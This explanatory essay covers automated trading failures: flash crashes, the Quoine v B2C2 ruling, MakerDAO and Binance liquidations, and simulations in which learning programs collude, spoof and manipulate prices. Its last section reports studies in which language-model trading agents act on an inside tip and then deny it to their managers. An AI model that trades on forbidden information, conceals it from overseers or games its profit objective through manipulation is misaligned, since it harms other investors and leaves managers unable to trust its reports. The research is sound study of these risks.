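Suppose a trader owes $80,000 and has put up 100,000 tokens as collateral, each meant to be worth $1. The lender liquidates the collateral if its value falls below 110% of the debt, or $88,000. In a burst of selling, the token drops to $0.65 on the exchange where the trader has an account, but still trades at $1.00 on four others.

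| Price the program uses | Token price | Value of collateral | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five exchanges | $0.93 | $93,000 | Position survives |
| Median of the five exchanges | $1.00 | $100,000 | Position survives |
| The trader's own exchange | $0.65 | $65,000 | Liquidation |

If the program sells all the tokens at $0.65, the trader loses them and still owes $15,000. At the price on the other four exchanges, the tokens would have covered the debt with $20,000 left over. The sale pushes the local price down further, which can trigger the next borrower's liquidation.

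An index of several exchanges isn't always better. The drop to $0.65 might be the first sign that the token is failing, in which case a lender that waits for the other exchanges to follow will recover less. A lender that can sell only on its own exchange will also get that exchange's price, whatever the index shows.

### Ether at ten cents

On 21 June 2017, a trader sold $12.5 million of ether in a single trade on GDAX, an exchange for professional traders owned by the American crypto company Coinbase, according to Gulf Times' *Cryptocurrency flash crash is said to draw scrutiny from CFTC*. Finance Magnates' *Ethereum Flash Crash Causes ETH to Temporarily Trade as Low as $0.10* (2017) quotes the exchange's explanation that this market order took the price from $317.81 to $224.48, a fall of 29.4%. The fall set off about 800 stop orders and margin liquidations, which briefly took the price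 down to $0.10. The Hill's *Financial watchdog probes major bitcoin exchange over ‘flash crash’* reported that the price was back near its earlier level within ten seconds.

A trader who owned 100 ether and had a stop-loss order at $250 could have received as little as $10 for a holding worth almost $32,000 moments earlier. As in the E-mini sale of 2010, the instruction had no price limit. There is a strong case that this was an omission, because traders use stop-loss orders to limit their losses, and a lender gains almost nothing by selling collateral at ten cents per ether.

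Coinbase said its matching engine had "operated as intended" and at first let the losses stand, but it reversed that decision two days later. Roberts reported in *Coinbase to Pay Back Ethereum Flash Crash Losses* (2017) that the company would use its own money to restore affected accounts to their value just before the fall. People who had bought cheap ether could keep it. Coinbase also stopped offering margin accounts, which it had introduced only that March, and the CFTC sent it a list of questions.

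### The trades behind Quoine v B2C2

A similar accident in Singapore two months earlier led to a lawsuit over trades made between two programs at an absurd price. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) sets out the facts.

Quoine ran a crypto exchange and made about 98% of its market-making trades itself, using a quoting program that took prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, so it lost its price data and stopped posting new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have reported the fault was switched off.

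Over the next six days, traders used up most of the remaining orders. Quoine's software valued borrowers' positions by simulating what would happen if they were closed against the exchange's own order book. As the book thinned, two customers who had borrowed ether, the firm Pulsar Trading Capital and the trader Yu Tomita, seemed unable to repay. On 19 April, the software started buying ether on their behalf at the best available price. It had no upper price limit and didn't check whether the customers could pay.

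The seller was B2C2, another market maker. Its program normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders in the book. If there were too few orders, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The program's designer, Maxime Boonen, had included the fallback so that it would always have a price to use. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, compared with about 12 at the market rate. The software spent about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which owned roughly 13.5.

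Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract because, under Quoine's terms, a filled order was irreversible. B2C2 won at trial, and in February 2020 the appeal judges upheld that result by four to one.

### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a mistake by only one party. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was wrong about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. If the other party merely should have known, a court may set the contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of law, but only if that party acted unconscionably. Both rules depend on what a person knew or should have known, but two programs made the trades with each other around midnight, while nobody was watching.

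The majority looked at what the programmer knew. Both programs were deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so B2C2's offers followed from choices Boonen had made earlier. The judges asked whether he had known, or should have known, that anyone accepting the fallback price would be doing so by mistake, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They also took into account anything he learned before the trades, so a programmer who discovers a fault elsewhere and leaves a program running to exploit it would get no protection.

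The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected that it is unrealistic to ask whether a programmer knew, when writing the code, about a mistake that happened later. The majority replied that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not its details.

B2C2 passed this test because of the trial judge's findings about Boonen, who had lowered the fallback price from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect the firm in extreme conditions. He thought trades at 10 bitcoin were unlikely and had not considered forced purchases by borrowers. The judge called the design opportunistic but not sinister.

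The majority also held that nobody had been mistaken about a term of the contract. Pulsar believed that it would trade near the market price, but the order placed for it was to buy at the best available price, and it bought at that price. Its mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. The judges applied a principle from *Smith v Hughes* that a false assumption of this kind doesn't undo a contract. In that English case of 1871, a racehorse trainer thought he was buying old oats and got new ones.

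Quoine wanted the court to consider what the traders would have agreed if they had met on a trading floor that night. The majority called this artificial, because the traders had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had kept no right to review the results.

Less than a month before the trades, Quoine had tried to add the missing term by posting a risk statement on its website, which warned that it might cancel transactions at an "aberrant value". All five judges agreed that the statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not told users that its terms had changed. The majority added that it wouldn't have applied anyway, since both programs had sent exactly the orders they were designed to send. The statement is still good evidence that Quoine cared about absurd prices before the trades, so its liquidation rule is a convincing example of an omitted term. The forgotten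 password update, which was an implementation fault, exposed the omission.

### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that there was no mistake about a term, but would have let Quoine cancel the trades under equity. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that the trades came from a fundamental error. Boonen evidently did, since at 6:15 the next morning he sent Quoine an e-mail with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently".

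The majority read the same e-mail as support for B2C2. It was sent after the trades, so it couldn't show what Boonen had known before them, and someone who had set a trap would be unlikely to report it. Both readings are reasonable, because the majority was asking whether B2C2 had planned to exploit a mistake, and Mance was asking whether it could fairly keep the proceeds of one.

Mance's best argument is that the programmer test almost never allows relief. For it to apply here, Boonen would have had to foresee this accident, or to believe that nobody could have a genuine reason to trade at his fallback price. The test also leaves out the state of the market when the trade was made, which is usually the best evidence that a price is an error. Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he didn't think that people who use them accept the results of every breakdown.

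Reversing completed trades makes it harder for traders to know which trades will stand. Mance answered this objection by saying that equity can refuse to cancel a trade once an innocent third party has an interest in it. But third parties can acquire an interest quickly. Before Quoine acted, B2C2's software had used nine other exchanges to sell almost a third of the bitcoin it received in the disputed trades. Nobody argued on appeal that these sales should prevent a reversal.

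An exchange can also avoid the problem by writing a clear cancellation rule, as American stock exchanges have done. Mance thought this proved little, because courts already give relief for misrepresentation and duress, which parties could also have covered in their contracts. In effect, he read "best available price" as including a limit that every trader takes for granted, while the majority enforced the words as written.

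The majority's test works best for programs like B2C2's, where a person chose the number 10. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for a program that could be said to have "a mind of its own". If a program learned its pricing from data, its programmer's intentions would explain much less about why it made a particular offer.

B2C2 asked for the bitcoin itself, but the trial judge refused to make Quoine hand it over because its price had risen so much that this would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. B2C2 was entitled to damages instead.

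### MakerDAO's auctions

MakerDAO is a lending system that runs as a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger. In 2020, its users could lock up ether in a "vault" and borrow Dai, a token meant to be worth $1. If the ether lost too much value, the system auctioned it for Dai. Independent traders called keepers ran bots that bid in these auctions, and MakerDAO relied on competition between them to produce a fair price.

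On 12 and 13 March 2020, as the pandemic hit financial markets, ether lost more than half its value. So many people tried to trade that the network jammed and transaction fees rose about tenfold. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that only about four keepers were active in the auctions. One had technical problems and couldn't bid for several hours, and another ran out of Dai. The other two began to bid tiny fractions of a Dai, and nobody outbid them.

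The system started 4,447 auctions for about 1,200 vaults. According to a count by the research company Whiterabbit, cited by ForkLog, bidders won 1,462 of the auctions, about a third, with bids of practically zero and received ether worth $8.325 million. Some winners got 50 ether at a time.

Suppose a vault held 50 ether worth $5,000 against a debt of 3,300 Dai. In a competitive auction, bidders would pay off the debt and the owner would get back up to $1,700 of ether. If the winning bid were zero, the bidder would take all 50 ether, the owner would get nothing, and 3,300 Dai would remain in circulation with no collateral behind them.

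MakerDAO's rules did cover the last of these problems. If an auction raised too little, the system created new MKR, the token whose holders vote on MakerDAO's rules, and sold it to make up the difference. After the crash, it sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, nearly all of the 5.4 million Dai shortfall. This made existing MKR less valuable, so its holders paid for the unbacked Dai. But the rules set no minimum bid to protect the borrowers.

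Delayed price feeds may have added to the borrowers' losses. The Block's *MakerDAO won't compensate Vaults affected by liquidations during the March market crash* (2020) reports that some vault owners expected liquidation when ether reached about $100, but the feed was late and the price fell to about $88. MakerDAO argued that the delay helped owners by giving them more time to add collateral, but many couldn't get a transaction through the congested network to do so.

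In September 2020, MakerDAO decided not to compensate the owners. The Block puts their loss at up to $2.5 million, much less than the $8.325 million of ether, because most of that ether would have gone to repay their debts anyway. MKR holders, who govern MakerDAO, had already paid for the shortfall, so they had an interest in refusing to pay more.

MakerDAO's voters first adjusted the auction settings to suit a slow network, and later gained the power to suspend auctions immediately, as Crowdfund Insider reported. By 2021 MakerDAO had also redesigned the auctions, and Kjaeer (2021) judged in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system* that it had fixed most of the problems behind the incident. MakerDAO found too little evidence to establish whether the zero bids were part of a planned attack, but the auction rules allowed them either way.

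### The liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, news of a possible extra 100% US tariff on Chinese goods set off selling in many markets. Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reported that a record $19 billion in crypto positions was wiped out that day.

On Binance, the largest crypto exchange, three tokens fell much further than the assets behind them. One was USDe, whose issuer tries to keep it at $1 by holding ether and an equal bet against it. USDe fell to about $0.65 on Binance but stayed near $1 on most other exchanges, according to Galaxy's *Crypto's Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*. WBETH, which its owner can redeem for ether, fell to $430.65, while 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* gives ether's own low as $3,435.

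Many customers had used these tokens as collateral, and Binance valued them at prices from its own market. According to a Binance notice (2025), the formula for WBETH gave a weight of 20% to the token's dollar price and 80% to its price in ether, converted to dollars. Both prices came from trading in WBETH on Binance, so panic selling there could push both down.

Binance had already announced on 6 October that it would value WBETH at the official redemption rate instead, to reduce the risk of such gaps. The change took effect earlier than planned, on 11 October, the day after the crash.

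"The value of the collateral" could therefore mean the price on Binance, the price elsewhere or the redemption value. The reference is unclear in the rule as a customer would state it, although Binance's code specified one reading exactly. For its futures contracts, Binance used a different measure, a "mark price" that excluded or discounted abnormal trades, as it explained in Deep News' *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* (2025).

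Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the investment firm Dragonfly, blamed Binance's price feed. In a post quoted in The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*, he argued that "good liquidation mechanisms don't trigger on flash crashes". But nobody can be sure during a crash that the price will recover. His argument is stronger for these three tokens than for ether, because prices elsewhere or the redemption rate showed at the time that Binance's prices were wrong.

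It is less clear how much the mispricing contributed to the wider crash. Liberty Street Economics' *Synthetic Stablecoins and Financial Stability* (2026), a post by two staff members of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, argues that investors leaving USDe helped push ether down. Binance says the market reached its low at about 21:20 UTC, while the three tokens lost most of their value after 21:36. By then, about 75% of the day's liquidations had already happened, according to MEXC's summary of Binance's later review. If these times are right, the mispricing didn't start the crash, though it badly hurt Binance's customers. Cryptonewz (2026) reported that Binance's system for moving money between accounts also slowed from 21:18 to 21:51, so some customers couldn't add collateral in time.

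Binance paid about $283 million to customers whose positions it had liquidated because of the mispriced tokens. It then added redemption prices to its indices and set a soft floor for the index price of USDe, as The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025) reported. The floor would prevent a repeat of October's liquidations, but if USDe failed permanently, Binance could keep lending against tokens worth much less than the floor.

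### Forced closing of profitable positions

Traders who had correctly bet on falling prices also lost positions that day. Many of them held perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. Every gain on such a contract is someone else's loss. If the losing trader runs out of collateral and the exchange has no other way to cover the remaining loss, the exchange closes winning positions early. This is called autodeleveraging. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes it as a last resort that charges losses to the winners by a published rule.

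Suppose one trader bets that 10 ether will rise from $4,000 each, with $4,000 of collateral, and another takes the opposite side. At $3,600, the first trader's collateral is gone. If the price drops to $3,300 before the exchange can sell the first trader's position, that trader has lost $7,000 and the exchange is $3,000 short. The exchange can close the second trader's position at $3,600, which pays that trader a profit of $4,000 instead of $7,000.

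A trader who made the bet to protect 10 ether held elsewhere is now exposed to any further fall in ether's price. The exchange's rule overrides the trader's instruction to keep the position open. The rule does at least specify what happens when nobody bids, which the simple liquidation rule does not. Outsiders can't always check how an exchange applied it. According to *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026), researchers can reconstruct the October closures on Hyperliquid, an exchange with public records, but can't fully audit each decision on Binance.

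### Reversal, compensation or nothing

The responses to these incidents rest on different views of what the rules meant.

| Case | Response | Implied view of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GDAX, 2017 | Trades stood, and Coinbase restored customers' accounts | The rule was valid, but customers shouldn't bear the result |
| Quoine, 2017 | Quoine reversed the trades, and the court found a breach of contract | Quoine: nobody agreed to absurd prices. The court: the written terms decide |
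| MakerDAO, 2020 | No compensation for borrowers | The auction code was the whole agreement |
| Binance, 2025 | Binance paid for losses from the mispriced tokens | Collateral should have been valued at a normal market price |

Reversing a trade depends most on what the rules were intended to do, because someone has to decide that the completed trade did not fit that purpose. Gemini, another crypto exchange, openly defended one reversal as "more in line with the spirit of what we intended". The other trader bears the loss and may have done nothing wrong.

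Compensation avoids that problem, and the company doesn't have to admit that its rule was defective. But the formula it uses to calculate compensation shows which losses it thinks the rule should have prevented. Coinbase restored the accounts it covered to their value before the crash. Binance paid the difference between the liquidation price and the market price at midnight UTC, about two hours later, according to The Block (2025). This covered customers' losses from the faulty prices but not from the general fall in the market.

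## Trading programs that learn to collude or manipulate

The programs in the incidents described so far followed rules that people had written. With reinforcement learning, people choose only a score, and the program learns how to maximize it. For a trading program, the obvious score is profit. In simulations, such programs have learned to stop competing with each other, to place fake orders and to push prices up before selling. Researchers have not yet documented a case in live markets with equally strong evidence.

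### What a reward of profit leaves out

Q-learning is one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can recognise and a column for every action it can take. Each cell holds a Q-value, an estimate of the profit that the action will bring in that situation, including later profit. After each trade, the program updates one cell:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just made + ρ × best value in the next situation)

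α is the weight of the latest experience, and ρ sets how much future profit counts relative to current profit. Suppose α is 0.01, ρ is 0.95 and a cell holds the value 100. The program takes that cell's action, earns 12 and lands in a situation whose best action is also worth 100. The new experience is worth 12 + 0.95 × 100 = 107, so the cell rises to 100.07. The program usually picks the action with the highest value but sometimes tries one at random, less often as training goes on.

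A dollar earned by deceiving another trader raises the program's estimate of an action's value as much as a dollar earned by forecasting a price. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) remarks that we could imagine people attaching an implicit "without doing anything bad" to every objective. The program's formula contains no such term, so a designer who wants one has to add a penalty or remove some of the actions, and both require a way to recognise bad behaviour.

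When a trading program learns to collude or manipulate, the problem is an omitted term in its objective if the owner wanted a lawful strategy, and a conflicting interest if the owner is happy with the profits however the program makes them.

### Two simulated speculators

Economists first studied learned collusion among sellers of ordinary goods. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors let Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and punished any program that undercut the others. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes a test for such punishment, in which researchers force one program to cut its price and watch whether its rivals retaliate.

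Collusion looks harder in a financial market, where traders can't see who placed which order and prices also move at random. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether it could happen there anyway. In each period of their simulation, a new asset trades once and then pays out its true value. The market has four kinds of participant:

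- Two speculators know the true value in advance and use Q-learning to decide how much to buy or sell.
- A noise trader places random orders.
- Background investors ignore news, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above.
- A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise trader's orders and sets the price, balancing the cost of holding the asset against the cost of mispricing it.

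A speculator's program uses only the current value and the previous period's value and price. With 10 possible values, 31 price levels and 15 order sizes, its table has 46,500 cells. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions of each experiment. Each session continued until neither program's strategy had changed for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

A made-up example based on the study's formulas shows why the speculators would gain from colluding. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than its average, and each unit the speculators buy raises the price by $1.

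| | Units A buys | Units B buys | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 4 | 4 | $8 | $16 | $16 |
| Cartel | 3 | 3 | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| A breaks ranks | 4.5 | 3 | $7.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |

Each speculator earns more if both hold back, but either can earn still more by trading more while the other holds back. Dou and colleagues measure collusion on a scale from 0 for competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. With little random trading and many background investors, their programs averaged about 0.75, with profits roughly 10% above the competitive level.

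### Punishment and shared mistakes

In that market, the programs held back because they had learned to punish each other for trading too much. The last price showed fairly reliably whether the other program had done so. To demonstrate the punishment, the researchers added an unexpected random order after training had finished. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade had no effect on what the programs did next. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made both programs trade aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and less aggressively in the one after.

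The researchers also forced one program to trade more for a single period. It gained at first, but then both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' tables, collusion fell to zero, which is the best evidence that the threat of punishment had kept profits high.

Neither program reasons about the other. Early in training, both act mostly at random, and aggressive trading pays well against a random opponent. Later both trade aggressively, so their profits shrink and the value of aggressive trading falls. Eventually cautious trading has the higher value after a moderate price move. When both programs trade cautiously, they produce another moderate move, so the profitable situation repeats. After a large move, aggressive trading still has the highest value, which works as a punishment.

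Heavy random trading makes the last price useless for detecting what the other program did. The programs still earned more than competitive profits because they shared an error in learning. Suppose aggressive trading is really worth 10 and cautious trading 9. If bad luck lowers a program's estimate for aggressive trading to 6, it switches to cautious trading and seldom tries aggressive trading again. If good luck raises the estimate to 14, the program keeps trading aggressively until further results bring the estimate back to 10. Only the underestimates last, and they mostly affect large trades because luck affects their results more.

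Dou and colleagues call collusion through this learning error "artificial stupidity" and collusion through punishment "artificial intelligence". When they forced one program to trade more in the noisy market, it gained at the other's expense and the other did not respond. The programs also colluded through the learning error instead of punishment whenever there were few background investors, however much random trading there was. With few such investors, the market maker focuses on setting an accurate price, so the speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and random orders dominate the price.

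Collusion was weakest at moderate levels of noise. The 2025 paper still found some there, but Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes that range as free of collusion. In the quiet market, each speculator earned about 54 on average in the simulation's units, and the background investors lost about 108. With more collusion, liquidity was also lower and prices reflected less of what the speculators knew.

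Regulators could make punishment harder to learn by limiting what such programs remember, but Dou and colleagues warn that this could make the learning error worse.

### Programs that plan ahead

The speculators in that experiment learned by reacting to past results. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a second study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, of programs that predict how a trade now will change their opportunities later. The market in this study includes positive-feedback investors, who buy because the price has been rising and sell because it has been falling.

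The programs learned to trade in the same direction, create a bubble, and then close their positions together at the feedback investors' expense. They could also do the reverse, pushing the price too low. In Goldstein's example, the asset's value really does increase, the programs push the price above that new value, and they sell as the price returns to it.

This is harder to sustain than trading less. Suppose two speculators have pushed an asset worth $100 up to $110 and plan to sell gradually. Each would do better by selling everything before the other does, so the plan becomes more fragile as the bubble grows. Punishment is also weak, because if one speculator defects early and no large bubble forms, there is little profit for the other to take away. The programs overcame both problems by learning a more complex set of price triggers, again without communicating.

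The programs settled on this strategy only when feedback trading was strong, meaning that enough investors followed trends. This result is more worrying for market stability than the earlier one. Traders who hold back make prices less informative, but these programs also make them more volatile.

### Learning to spoof

A program can learn to manipulate a market on its own. Byrd simulated a stock market with 1,010 traders, ten of which predicted short-term price changes from the balance of bids and asks in the order book. He added a Q-learning program whose reward was its realised profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. Its possible actions included buying immediately, posting a bid just below the market, cancelling its orders and selling.

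The program learned that spoofing was the most profitable strategy. It could buy shares, post bids that it would later cancel, wait for other traders to raise the price in response, and sell. Byrd had made the discovery fairly easy by supplying the necessary actions and checking beforehand that a hand-written spoofing strategy was profitable. But he didn't include spoofing in the reward, and each action is legal and common on its own.

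As a remedy, Byrd trained a neural network to recognise spoofing from sequences of 20 actions. It learned from 2.6 million examples, about 3% of which came from the hand-written spoofer. In one version of the remedy, the recogniser's score reduces the reward:

adjusted profit = profit × (1 − spoofing score)

With a score of 0.9, a profit of $100 counts as $10. Another version makes the program less likely to choose an action that would complete a suspicious sequence. With the recogniser's guidance, the program stayed profitable but earned less than it could have by spoofing.

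The added term can work only as well as the recogniser, which learned from one designer's idea of spoofing. Byrd cites earlier work in which a spoofing program learned to avoid detection by disguising its orders as market making.

Settings that aren't designed to control manipulation can also affect it. Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024) found in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* that a learning market maker spoofs more often when it is set to tolerate more risk from holding stock. A manager who changed that setting might think the decision was only about risk.

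### Manipulation through price impact

Manipulation can be profitable even without fake orders when large trades move the price less per share than small ones. Suppose a trade of *n* shares moves the price by √*n* cents, and the trader gets the average of the prices before and after the trade. Buying 16 shares one at a time raises the price from $100.00 to $100.16, at an average cost of $100.08. Selling all 16 at once lowers the price by only 4 cents, at an average of $100.14. The trader makes 96 cents without knowing anything about the company. If the price moved in proportion to the size of the trade, the sale would take it back to $100.00 and the profit would be zero.

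*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) tested whether a learning program could find ways to profit by manipulating prices. The program traded over 21 steps and had to start and finish with no shares, so any expected profit had to come from its own effect on the price. The paper compared it with a statistical method that knew the correct form of the market model but had to estimate the model's parameters from the same amount of data.

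At moderate volatility, the learning program found profitable manipulation and did better than the statistical method. The statistical method won when volatility was low, and neither succeeded when it was high. The simulated market was also unusually easy to exploit, since impact grew with only the 0.1 power of trade size. (In the example above, it grows with the 0.5 power.)

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) simulated 2,000 days of trading under some of the rules of mainland Chinese stock markets. The trained program went through about nine cycles of buying, wash trading, gradual selling and a short reset. Wash trading means buying and selling at the same time to make a stock look active. The program made money in all 20 runs, with an average return of 37.7%.

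Wash trading would be the easiest part for a regulator to prohibit, but the profits didn't depend on it. When wash trades no longer affected prices, the program completed fewer cycles but earned slightly more. The cycles came from small investors copying each other and from the way their trades moved the price. A list of forbidden actions would therefore have missed the main cause.

### How much the simulations prove

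Some critics object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, points out that colluding means having a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that there is no agreement, communication or intent. He is right about the ordinary meaning. His objection is especially strong for the shared learning error, where each program passes up profit it could have earned on its own. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that Calvano's terminology may exclude this case, and they define collusion by its results instead. The investors on the other side of the trades lose money whether or not this is called collusion.

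A more practical objection is that training would take too long. If each period lasted one second of a normal American trading day, 20 million periods would take more than three years and 50 billion would take about 8,500. Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms often train programs in simulated markets before using them. Newer methods are also much faster. Frick (2026) found in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that programs setting prices for two sellers could reach a collusive result within 50,000 periods, or about two trading days at one period per second. In 36% of his simulations, the programs learned to punish a one-period price cut enough to make it unprofitable.

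Faster learning doesn't fully answer the objection, because the programs in both studies learned together in the same market. Rival trading firms train their programs separately, each against its own guess about what competitors will do. The studies don't show that programs trained this way would coordinate when they traded in the same market.

The simulated markets are also small and simple. Dou and colleagues' main experiments have two speculators who know an asset's exact value, and collusion generally weakened as the number of speculators rose towards nine. In a real market, a new competitor could profit from information that the colluding programs had left out of the price. Goldstein argues that these results should transfer to real markets better than results from experiments with people, because being in a laboratory doesn't itself change how an algorithm behaves. But real markets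 may reward different behaviour than simulated ones do.

Market evidence can't yet show whether trading programs are learning to collude. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) describes a similar problem in research on product prices, where a firm may introduce a better pricing model at the same time as a learning program, and either could explain higher profits. In the simulations, researchers identified punishment by interfering with one program and watching the other, but outsiders can't run that test on trading firms' private software. The lack of a documented live case is therefore only weak evidence that learned collusion isn't happening.

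### The problem of intent

American futures law defines spoofing as placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before it trades. Byrd notes that the CFTC's guidance excludes merely reckless trading, and suggests that a program's inadvertent spoofing may therefore not currently be a violation.

Intent is harder to establish for a Q-learning program than it was for Navinder Sarao, who chose the spoofing strategy himself and pleaded guilty. The program may assign a high value to placing a bid only because cancelling the bid later tends to lead to a profitable sale. A prosecutor could argue that this amounts to an intent to cancel. But the program stores the value as a single number that doesn't show where the profit came from, and the person who deployed the program may never have examined its strategy.

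Competition law has a similar gap. Dou and colleagues explain that enforcement looks for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent, because people usually need to communicate to collude. Goldstein argues that this approach may have to change for algorithms. A rule based on results would avoid the question of intent but be hard to apply. Cautious trading doesn't prove collusion, since even a single informed trader has good reason to trade that way, and the competitive level of profit is far harder to calculate in a real market than in a simulation.

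Another approach is to ask what the program's owner knew, as the Singapore judges in *Quoine v B2C2* asked what the programmer knew. That was a contract case, but similar reasoning could apply to a firm that uses a program even though its own tests showed it spoofing. But unless the law also requires such tests, this approach gives firms a reason not to run them.

### Jonathan Hall's warning

The speech *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) gave an early official account of these risks, focusing on possible future programs based on neural networks. Hall was an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, but he spoke in a personal capacity. He said he saw no sign of these risks in the market at the time, and cited a Dutch survey in which trading firms mostly used simpler statistical models. He returned to the subject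 in November 2026.

One of the two programs he imagined, "Val", estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimates. It could fail suddenly in unfamiliar conditions, and if many firms used similar programs, they could all make the same mistake. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* raises the same concern about traders that share an underlying model.

The trading program "Flo", which predicts what other traders will do, might learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits and then make a shock worse to benefit from it. This tendency could stay hidden on ordinary days. Hall noted that human traders already have the same incentive, which regulators try to control through rules against market abuse. He argued that traders seek profit, while the public needs a stable market with accurate prices.

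Hall proposed three remedies:

- Firms should train and test these programs extensively, including in simulated markets with other learning programs, and give them strict loss limits, human oversight and a kill switch.
- They should train the programs to follow the regulators' rule book, and repeat this training so that the programs don't lose what they have learned.
- They should keep running stress tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and use them to look for hidden incentives to amplify shocks.

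Hall also held the managers responsible. If a firm chooses a complex program over a simpler one and the difference causes harm, he thinks its managers can't use the program's unpredictability as an excuse. This avoids part of the problem of intent, because a regulator can ask whether managers controlled the program properly without deciding what the program intended.

Training on the rule book should work better against spoofing than against collusion. A program could obey a ban on secret agreements and still learn to punish a rival through prices, because it never makes an agreement. Testers could detect such punishment in Hall's simulated markets by forcing one program to trade more and watching how the others respond. The same test would miss the shared learning error, because the other program in Dou and colleagues' noisy market did not respond.

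## Experiments with language-model traders

A language model can trade as soon as it receives instructions, because its training text already covers merger tips, market panics and the law on insider trading, whereas a Q-learning program starts with an empty table and may need millions of trades to find a strategy. Researchers can change one sentence of the language model's instructions, or one headline in the news it receives, and see whether its trades change.

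The early experiments gave a single model a tempting message. In 2026, researchers also simulated markets with hundreds of agents, where decisions that each look reasonable can together cause a crash.

### The insider-trading test of 2023

At a British government AI safety summit in November 2023, members of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce presented a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Fortune (2023) reported that, in a sandbox, OpenAI's GPT-4 played "Alpha", an investment system for a fictional firm called WhiteStone.

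The firm's staff told Alpha in messages that the firm was struggling and that trading on inside information was forbidden. One message also passed on a tip about a merger that was not yet public, and Alpha bought the shares. The Inquirer's *AI bots can lie and perform insider trading* quotes the reason it gave: "The risk associated with not acting seems to outweigh the insider trading risk." Alpha denied using inside information when asked, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*.

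The instructions were unambiguous about this trade, and a competent stranger would have known that the firm's policy ruled it out. Even so, the model's rate of insider trading changed substantially when Apollo's researchers reworded the instructions to favour profit or to strongly discourage the trade.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) questions whether the denial counts as deception, since the prompt told the model to play a trading bot with an elaborate persona. A firm whose trading agent lied to its managers would have the same legal problem either way. But if the model was continuing a story about a trader under pressure, the test is weaker evidence of how it would behave without that story.

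### Later models in similar tests

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, built 149 prompts from the wording of Apollo's test and gave them to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model. The model mostly refused, but made the trade in a minority of cases. The "refusal" category included every answer that neither made the trade nor found it, so some of these answers may have been confused rather than principled. The researchers call the work preliminary.

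*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) studied the denial rather than the trade, using two open models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. In this version, Alpha had already traded on the tip, and the question was whether it had received non-public information. The study compared how strongly each model favoured the false answer under different conditions.

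Both models favoured concealment more when the manager did not already know about the tip, by an average of 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The difference depended heavily on how the questions were worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones.

Shkolnikov also gave Alpha the objective of maximising quarterly returns. This made both models favour concealment more, even when it would forfeit the profit. The comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that an instruction to maximise returns works differently from the reward formula of a Q-learning program. It may make the model imitate the kind of trader who would receive it.

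An explicit tactic affected concealment more than a motive did. In one condition, Alpha had the goal of protecting its gains and had information that an honest report would reverse the trade. Another condition added an instruction to present the trade as the result of public analysis, which raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

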